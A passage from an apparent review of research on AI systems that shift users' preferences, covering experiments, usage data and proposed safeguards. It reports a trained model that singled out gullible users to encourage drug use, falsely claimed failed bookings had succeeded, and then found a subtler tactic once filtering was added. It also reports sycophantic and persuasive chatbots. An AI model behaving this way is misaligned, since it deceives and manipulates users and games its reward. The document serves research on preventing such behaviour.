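The model had already been through safety training and behaved well in most settings at first. Within a few rounds of the new training, it encouraged drug use, left out the risks of smoking and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The false claims about bookings are deceptive inflation, like the hidden installation errors.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with a population in which only 2% of users did. A short background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the other 98% suitable advice. It could still tell the groups apart when the text no longer called anyone gullible.

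The reward for this can be small. Suppose that encouragement earns +1 from the 2% and −1 from everyone else, and that good advice earns the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, while giving each group the response it prefers earns 1. That gain of 0.04 is enough reason to single people out if nothing in the training penalizes it.

Williams and colleagues then tried two safeguards. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour barely declined, though the model scored better on public safety tests. The second used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about bookings to the subtler tactic of talking users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really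 wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not help find the problem, because a model that harmed only 2% of users scored the same as it had before training.

The experiment shows that a common kind of training can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it. The researchers chose what the users would reward, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real users reward manipulation. In the therapy setting, the model exploited a wish that users already had. Only the advice setting resembles Bob's case, because the model got more reward later by first changing what the user did. Bob's case also implies that influence becomes more attractive over longer horizons. Conversations of up to ten steps did not make the model noticeably more harmful than shorter ones, but Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so the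 implication remains untested.

### What real users reward

Later studies partly fill this gap with ratings from real people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots that endorsed whatever users had done with chatbots that did so less readily. Participants rated the quality of the flattering answers about 9% higher and were more willing to use the flattering chatbot again. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) had 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots. Just under 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

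The same pattern appears in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example because the user had let Claude make a moral decision for them. Among the conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

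In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of training AI to influence real people. They trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's political opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised the persuasive effect of openly available models by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. For a model small enough to run on a laptop, the effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

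Users reward some answers that may distort their judgement, and optimising a system to change people's opinions makes it change them more. But these studies do not show that any company's product has learned to change its users' preferences because the new ones were easier to satisfy.

### Political opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues also ran the largest study of the effect itself. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, chatbots argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with related statements before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points out of 100. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original shift remained.

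Much of this change seems to have come from changes in belief. Chatbots told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across eight rhetorical strategies, those that produced more checkable claims tended to persuade more. Access to personal details about the participant added less than half a point. A person who supports a policy because of new evidence may want the same things as before, which would make this a weak example of preference change. But the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so some participants probably changed their minds because of false claims.

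A chatbot can also influence people's views without arguing with them, by suggesting text as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), people often didn't notice this influence. A later experiment, cited by Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found that warnings don't reliably protect people from it.

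### Moral judgements and basic values

Opinions on a policy are fairly easy to change, but chatbots can also change judgements about right and wrong, which lie closer to what a person cares about. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Some of the gap could come from the less flattering chatbot, which may have pushed back. Cheng and colleagues (2026) published an extended version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. These results don't show how many people later apologised, only what they said they would do.

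Two smaller studies checked whether changes in moral judgement last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below.

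Where the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. Ratings after the neutral chats hardly changed, and participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Extreme first answers tend to be less extreme the second time by chance, which could explain some of the movement because the persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule this out. Participants' views on how severely to punish the offenders changed less consistently, which suggests a shift in particular judgements rather than in a whole moral outlook.

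Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether chatbots can change a broader moral outlook. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, and a week later discussed each one with a chatbot. One version reasoned from moral rules that nobody may break, and the other from what produces the most well-being. Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles.

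The researchers measured the difference between the groups with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Right after the discussions, *d* was 0.90 for rule-based judgement and 0.98 for judgement by consequences. Two weeks later, it was 0.53 and 0.73. Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have repeated answers they remembered. The study also had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot.

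All of these chatbots had instructions to take a side, but Rahman and colleagues tested chatbots with instructions to help people think and recommend nothing. They asked 200 American adults to advise people with real dilemmas, such as an 18-year-old who has a sports scholarship but whose stepfather wants him to study law. Before giving their second piece of advice, 150 participants discussed the case with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it.

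After each piece of advice, everyone filled in a questionnaire on basic values such as achievement, tradition and care for others. Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones. The shift was between 0.31 and 0.43 on a six-point scale (*d* = 0.37–0.51). By the end of the next task, which involved no AI, the shift had almost disappeared. The session typically took half an hour.

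This effect arose without any instruction to produce it, and it involved the deepest kind of preference that any of these experiments measured. It also faded fastest. If the researchers had stopped after the second questionnaire, they could have mistaken a temporary change of emphasis for a change in values.

### Weeks of use

The clearest changes in what people say they want after repeated use are about AI itself. Three large trials followed people for three or four weeks. Shi, Fang and colleagues (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026) worked with OpenAI and varied the topics that people discussed with ChatGPT each day. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it either encourage or avoid a relationship with users. Ibrahim and colleagues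 compared flattering and neutral chatbots.

| Trial | Length and sample | Comparison | Difference in what people said they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 28 days, 981 people | Personal topics or impersonal ones | Share who would discuss personal issues with AI: up 11.6 percentage points, against a fall of 1.2 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, 2,028 people | AI that seeks a relationship or avoids one | Intention to seek AI companionship: 5.8 points higher out of 100 |
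| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks, 1,364 people | Flattering AI or neutral AI | Preference for close friends and family over AI as advisers: 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale |

In the first trial, the share of people who would discuss personal issues with another human fell from 83% to 72% among those who had talked to ChatGPT about personal topics. They could still have simply learned that the chatbot was better than they thought, which would give them reason to use it more. In related experiments, Shi and colleagues had people share an emotional experience with either a chatbot or a human stranger for five minutes. Those who talked to the chatbot found it more supportive than they had expected, and 70% of them chose AI for the next such conversation, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. The 28-day trial also lost many participants, and its analysis covers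 only the 981 of 2,539 enrolled people who met all its requirements.

Learning is a less convincing explanation for the results of Kirk and colleagues. At first, people found the relationship-seeking model 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the distant one. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, yet people who had used the relationship-seeking model were sadder to part from it and more interested in AI companionship afterwards. In the trial as a whole, 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. After a month of conversations, users of the relationship-seeking model showed no measurable gain in emotional or social health over users of the distant one. Repeated use seems to matter, because the model's manner had no significant effect on the wish for AI companionship in a separate group who talked to it only once.

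Ibrahim and colleagues also found that users of the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7), but spent as much time with other people as before. Both this trial and Shi's found changes in what people said, but neither shows that they withdrew from anyone.

These changes resemble the racketeering that Critch and Russell describe, in which a system makes its users rely on it more. A company that rewards a model for engagement would also reward some of this behaviour. In the 28-day trial, people whose chatbot more often affirmed their feelings were more likely to prefer AI afterwards, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier preference. This correlation may not be causal, since people who were growing more attached may also have shared more feelings.

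### Real conversations

Experiments measure how chatbots can affect people, but not how often they do. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used language models to classify the conversations so that no researcher had to read private chats. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In most of these, Claude confirmed what the user already believed, including elaborate stories of persecution. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

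The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and 0.018% showed actions at odds with the user's own values. For instance, some users sent messages that Claude had written and later said the words weren't really theirs. At a hundred million conversations a day, 0.048% would be 48,000 conversations.

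Sharma and colleagues detected no case in which a user's value judgements had become distorted. This is weak evidence that none had, because each transcript covers a single conversation and the main sign of such a change would be regret or resentment. Influenced Bob would express neither. He would come back content and ask for more conspiracy theories, and a classifier with no record of natural Bob would have nothing to compare him with.

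### Recommender systems

Recommender systems have shaped what people see for much longer than chatbots have, and researchers have tested changes to them on real users, with mixed results. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, experiments that showed Facebook and Instagram users less from politically like-minded sources did not reduce polarised or extreme attitudes as expected. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes other changes to people's feeds that, over three months, had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other major attitudes. When researchers removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, users knew less about politics but their attitudes did not change.

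A smaller experiment, which gave 750 people different news recommenders or none, did find an effect. Prolonged use of a recommender that favoured negative stories increased hostility between political camps, while one that balanced positive and negative stories made people's positions less polarised over time.

The null results are evidence against the idea that any change to a feed quickly changes its users, but they do not rule out that feeds influence people. Most participants had presumably used these platforms for years, and removing an influence for three months may not undo its earlier effects. The experiments also compared one version of a feed with another, whereas an inaction baseline is how people would have developed with no feed at all.

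A change in what people watch or click doesn't prove that their tastes have changed. A viewer may pick a different film just because a recommendation made it sound good. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) followed film viewers for more than six months, recorded what they expected of films they hadn't seen, and found that much of the influence of recommendations on their choices came from the information the recommendations provided.

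### What nobody has measured

The main gap in the evidence is whether long use causes lasting change in fundamental preferences. In the chatbot experiments above, the longest period of use was four weeks, and the latest follow-up came about a month after a persuasive conversation. The one experiment that measured a full range of basic values lasted half an hour. Most results come from questionnaires, which record what people say they want rather than what they do when the choice has consequences.

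A better test would give some people an assistant for a year and others none, and measure both groups' values and real decisions before, during and several months after. The group without an assistant would show how preferences drift by themselves. This would estimate the inaction baseline for a population, but not for any one person, since nobody can observe how a particular user would have developed without the assistant. The trial would be difficult to run because people's basic values usually change only over years, so the effects might be small, and because many participants in the comparison group would use AI anyway. Even a clear result would not settle whether the change was legitimate.

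### From chatbots to assistance games

None of the systems in these studies was trained to play an assistance game. Most learned partly from human ratings, and in many of the experiments researchers then told them to persuade or flatter. The evidence about people still applies, because the same words affect a reader in the same way whatever objective produced them. An assistant that talks to its user can therefore change their opinions, their judgements and how much they want its company.

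The evidence about incentives applies only partly to assistance games. Williams and colleagues trained their model by rewarding it for winning approval, whereas an assistance game rewards the machine for satisfying the user's preferences, θ. The machine's incentive to change those preferences therefore depends on whether θ can change and which version of θ determines the reward. No experiment has examined this incentive with real people whose preferences can change. The test of AssistanceZero, for example, used a fixed blueprint.

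## Can the reason to change people be designed away?

The assistant in Bob's example turned him into a conspiracy theorist because it planned at least three steps ahead, counted the reward it gained through his new preferences, and lost no reward for changing them. Researchers have tried to remove each of these conditions. Others have given the assistant a target that doesn't refer to what the person wants. All these methods block some kinds of influence but allow others, and several also block changes that people would welcome.

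### Planning less far ahead

Researchers have disagreed about whether a system should plan far ahead. Some wanted short-sighted systems because these would have no reason to invest in changing people. But YouTube explored longer planning horizons, partly to get rid of clickbait. Carroll and colleagues, who introduced the dynamic-reward model, reconcile the two views by showing that a longer horizon has three separate effects.

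Training a system on longer runs makes more kinds of influence possible. If winning someone over takes twenty conversations, a system trained on runs of ten never gets that far and can't learn to do it. The same limit stops it from learning to teach a subject that takes twenty lessons.

A longer horizon also gives influence more time to make up for an initial loss in score. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy theory scores 110 less than doing nothing, and influence has the higher total score from the third step. If influenced Bob valued conspiracy theories at only 11 instead of 100, each later one would score only 1 more than doing nothing, and influence would have the higher total only over a horizon of at least 112 steps. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1, a general result about real-time scoring, likewise holds however small the gain per step. Shortening the horizon therefore removes only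 influence that would take longer than the horizon to outscore doing nothing.

The third effect works in the other direction, because a longer horizon can reveal the harm that influence does later. Clickbait is the standard case. Suppose that it makes a trusting reader permanently disillusioned, and that readers value each item as follows:

| | Ordinary news | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 5 | 8 |
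| Disillusioned reader | 1 | 2 |

A system that considers only the current step always shows clickbait, because clickbait earns more than news both at first (8 against 5) and after clickbait has been shown (2 against 1). Over ten steps it earns 8 + 9 × 2 = 26, while ordinary news would have earned 50. A system that plans two steps ahead shows the news, because news now and clickbait next earns 5 + 8 = 13, while clickbait both times earns 8 + 2 = 10. If it makes a new plan after every step, it faces the same choice each time and keeps postponing the clickbait.

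So even with the shortest possible horizon, a system gains from influence that raises its reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues also warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly short-sighted. For instance, a developer might train several versions to win the next click, then keep whichever got the most clicks over a month. That selection favours slow influence even though no version plans for it.

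### Ignoring what the system gains through the person

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) put no limit on how far ahead a system plans, but exclude from its score whatever it gains by changing people. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily specify a reward for it and a system could easily do harm by acting on it deliberately. Political beliefs are an example, because people disagree about how to rank them and might think it wrong to program a ranking.

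The method starts from a causal diagram with boxes for the system's action, the person's preferences, the rest of the world, and the reward. Arrows run from the action to the preferences and the rest of the world, and from each of those to the reward. A system can have a reason to control anything on a path of arrows from its action to its reward, and here one such path runs through the person's preferences.

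Designers can't stop an assistant's actions from affecting people's preferences, but they can leave that influence out of the calculation by scoring each action as though the person's preferences were what they would have been under some default action. Any effect the action has on the reward by changing the rest of the world still counts.

In the office-supplies game, persuading an indifferent person to want only paperclips raised the value of ninety paperclips from 45 to 90. A path-specific objective values the paperclips by the preferences the person would have had without the persuasion, so they are still worth 45. Fifty of each item is worth 50, so the assistant gains nothing by persuading the person. Armstrong and colleagues' uninfluenceable learning applies the same idea to how a machine learns its reward function.

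Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking that path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent scores every plan as though the person were still on the path, so the short way looks useless and the agent takes the long way.

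The researchers then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It now sometimes pushed the person in by accident, and then took the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what people want, since an agent should respond to changes that have already happened. The result is more worrying when the change is to a person's preferences. An assistant that always treats Bob's present preferences as fixed has no reason to convert him, but if it converts him by accident, it will show him conspiracy theories from then on.

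How often such accidents happen depends on the environment. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system earned a point per click, users who clicked became more active, and all users grew more interested in whatever they were shown. Ordinary training led the system to attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable. Path-specific training slowed the drift in tastes, kept accuracy about the same, and took less than 15% more training time.

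This method did not stop users' tastes from drifting. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat, because the simulated users came to like what they saw. An accurate recommender changed them faster, since it showed football fans more football. An earlier method, which moved each system to a different group of users at every step, had the same problem. It slowed the drift at first because the systems learned slowly, but it eventually made them more accurate, and tastes drifted more.

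Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if accidental effects are unlikely to do harm, a property Farquhar and colleagues call stability. One bad example can disprove stability, but they see no easy way to prove it. The articles that interest someone most, given their present views, might also be the ones that radicalise them, in which case a system would radicalise people just by recommending well. Derek the poet is a similar case, because a path-specific score based on doing nothing favours making him a poet, just as natural-shift scoring does.

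The method also needs an estimate of how the person's preferences would have developed under the default action. Experiments can't identify such effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a default policy that the designers trust, using a rule for how preferences usually develop, or holding preferences at their present value.

### Penalising the change

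Designers can also make a system lose points for the changes it causes, whether or not it had a reason to cause them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this before the dynamic-reward model existed. Russell and Hadfield-Menell are also authors. Their method has to predict how a new recommender would change people before any company releases it:

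1. Collect records of what users saw and what they clicked.
2. Train a model to estimate each user's preferences at the next step. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the training combines each estimate with an assumed rule for how people choose, then checks the resulting prediction against the actual click.
3. Simulate the new recommender. The model estimates a user's preferences, the recommender offers some items, and the model picks one. This simulated choice joins the user's history, and the process repeats.
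4. Compare the result with "safe shifts", which are developments the designers are fairly willing to trust.

Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts. In the first, a user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the second, which they call the natural shift, preferences develop as they would if the recommender picked items at random. They would have liked to know how someone's tastes would develop if that person could see and process everything available, but no data on such a person can exist.

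The penalised recommender gets three scores for every item a user chooses: how much the user likes it now, how much they would have liked it with their initial preferences, and how much they would have liked it after a natural shift. An item that appeals only to someone the recommender has already changed does well on the first score and badly on the other two.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences they could read exactly. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle. Everyone started near 130°, and choices were more predictable around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could win more engagement by moving people towards one of those points. The table shows total scores over ten steps, rounded to one decimal place:

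| Items judged by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.7 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Initial preferences | 2.0 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Natural preferences | 2.0 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Sum | 9.7 | 6.3 | 12.9 | 16.1 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving its users into one region of the circle, where they chose items they would not have valued at all with their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, long-horizon training kept users much closer to both safe shifts.

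Engagement fell from 7.5 to 5.3, or about 30%, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalised recommender got less engagement than even the unpenalised short-sighted one, which a company that earns money per click may not accept. The outcome also depends on the weights, which were equal for all three scores. By the figures in the table, the manipulative recommender would have beaten the penalised one if initial and natural preferences had each been weighted below about 0.18.

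Real companies can't observe their users' preferences directly, so the researchers repeated the training using only the learned model. Judged by the users' true preferences, the penalised recommender still did far better, with a sum of 15.5 against 3.4 for the manipulative one. The model ranked the two correctly but put the manipulative recommender at 7.2, more than twice its true score, so a company relying on the model would have underestimated how bad that recommender was.

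These results come from a simulation designed to reward manipulation. "Preference" here means whatever explains the next click, which is very different from what people care about over years. The penalty also treats good and bad changes alike. If a recommender introduces someone to opera and they come to love it, the change counts against the system unless random recommendations would have had the same effect.

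### Widening the person's options

With horizon limits, path-specific objectives and penalties, the assistant's score still depends on the person's preferences. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) remove this dependence in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They train an assistant to increase the person's empowerment, which is how much the person's actions affect what happens later. They measure empowerment as mutual information, the number of bits that the person's current action reveals about the future.

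Suppose a person stands in a hall with four locked doors, each leading to a different room. Nothing the person does affects where they end up, so their empowerment is 0. If an assistant unlocks all the doors and the person uses each equally often, their choice determines which of the four rooms they reach, and their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The assistant has helped without finding out which room the person wanted.

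Myers and colleagues tested an empowerment-based assistant in a simulated kitchen with three layouts, where it worked with a program trained to imitate people. It scored 72, 8 and 91. An assistant that acted at random scored 59, 6 and 69, and one that inferred a reward function from behaviour scored 60, 6 and 39. The reward-inferring assistant did little better than random in two layouts and much worse in the third, so the comparison is weak evidence of how empowerment would fare against a good assistance-game method such as AssistanceZero.

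Myers and colleagues also proved that if the person is Boltzmann-rational, can eventually reach every state, and is equally likely to have any of a wide range of goals, then over a long enough horizon, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. The average is taken over all the goals the person might have, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the person's actual goal. They give the example of a couple who want a child. Having one would leave the couple fewer options for where to go on holiday, but we wouldn't want an assistant to stop them from having one.

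An assistant with this target gains nothing from making someone easier to satisfy, because satisfaction isn't part of its score. But the score still depends on the person's preferences, because Myers and colleagues measure empowerment by how the person currently behaves, and preferences affect behaviour. If the person in the hall goes through the same door 97% of the time and through each of the others 1% of the time, their empowerment is only 0.24 bits, even though all four doors are unlocked. An assistant able to change preferences could raise it to 2 bits by making the person indifferent between the rooms. The program in the kitchen test had fixed habits, so the test could not show whether an assistant would learn to do this.

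The older definition of empowerment avoids the problem by using the most varied behaviour possible instead of the person's actual behaviour. Four unlocked doors then always count as 2 bits. But this definition is harder to calculate in complicated settings, and it gives the assistant credit for unlocking rooms the person will never want to enter.

People may also want to make fewer decisions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings users gave to potentially disempowering conversations could partly reflect a robust desire to defer. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have to go against that desire.

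In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues adapted the idea to language models that help people write code. Their assistant writes only what is predictable and leaves the next real decision to the programmer. To train it, they take existing code and use a language model to estimate how likely each next piece is. If the pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the probability of the sequence so far falls from 0.9 to 0.72, 0.50 and then 0.20. With a threshold of 0.25, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and then stop.

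In a blind comparison with an untrained model limited to short suggestions, 78% of 18 programmers said they would rather use the new assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, and the other model made 333. The study shows that people like an assistant that stops at the right point, at least for short programming puzzles. It didn't measure whether either assistant changed what anyone wanted.

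The assistant is trained only to imitate existing code, so the training itself gives it no reason to change people, but it could still change them as a side effect. Ellis and colleagues suggest writing assistance as another use. In an essay on whether social media is good for society, the most predictable next sentence is probably a conventional opinion. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, suggestions of this kind shifted what writers said they believed.

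More recently, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposed counting all the goals a person could have, without any belief about which ones they do have. For each possible goal, the assistant estimates the chance that the person would achieve it if they tried, with a discount for delay. It squares these chances, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. The result is the person's power in bits, so someone who can reliably achieve any of eight goals has 3 bits. Squaring favours reliable options, so four goals that each have a 50% chance count only as much as one certain goal.

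This assistant would have no reason to convert Bob, because the same goals count before and after his conversion. But it would also have no reason to avoid converting him, unless his new beliefs made him worse at getting things done. It also needs a model of how people behave given each goal, so it still has an assistance game's difficulty in linking behaviour to preferences. The paper is theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham leave tests to a companion paper.

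Their formula adds up the power of many people, giving most weight to those who have least. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) shows why an assistant with a single user may need something similar. In small simulated worlds where people had to get past boxes to reach their goals, an assistant trained to help one person reduced the empowerment of a bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the conditions. The assistant's score didn't count the bystander's options, so this happened without any goal of harming the bystander.

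### An influence budget

*Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 proposal by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, starts from the view that AI will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should measure this influence and set limits to it. The proposal divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. It also keeps the person's beliefs separate from their preferences, unlike the dynamic-reward model. The assistant still tries to improve the person's well-being, but only within five constraints:

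- **Inner coherence:** it must not create too much conflict between the layers, for instance by feeding a short-term want that undermines a long-term commitment.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person, looking back at the end, must not regret too much of what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** preferences must stay within a set distance of how they would have developed under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences must not be expected to grow.
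- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the assistant is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Together, the five constraints can separate cases that the reward numbers alone cannot. Bob would look back on his conversion with approval, so it passes reflective endorsement. But it gives him false beliefs and changes him a great deal, so the limits on error and influence can rule it out. Derek would regret having become a poet, so reflective endorsement can protect him. If tired Diana has a standing commitment to exercise, a nudge brings her momentary want into line with that commitment. The nudge involves no false belief and has a small effect, so all five constraints could allow it.

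Whether they would do so depends on details that the proposal leaves open, including how to separate the layers, how to measure distance, which baseline to use and where to set each limit. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this, and add that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. They report no experiments.

The one limit on influence that they write out in full adds up the distance from the baseline over all time steps, so any lasting change, however small or welcome, eventually pushes the total past any fixed maximum. If an assistant permanently shifts someone's preferences by 2 points, the total reaches 20 after ten steps and 200 after a hundred. A second limit is meant to control the speed of change, but it caps the distance from the baseline at each moment, so an assistant could make the whole permitted change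 in one step.

The formula also compares averages. Suppose an assistant has an even chance of pushing a person's political views 40 points to the left or 40 points to the right. The expected position doesn't change, so the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect this, because it compares probabilities instead of averages. Averages across many users can also hide harm to a few, such as the 2% of users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot singled out.

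All five constraints depend on knowing what the person wants and believes, which Kanwal and Tran expect the system to infer from behaviour, feedback and language during the interaction. But an assistant that can influence what people tell it can also influence the measurements that are supposed to limit it, so at least some of those measurements would have to come from outside the conversation.
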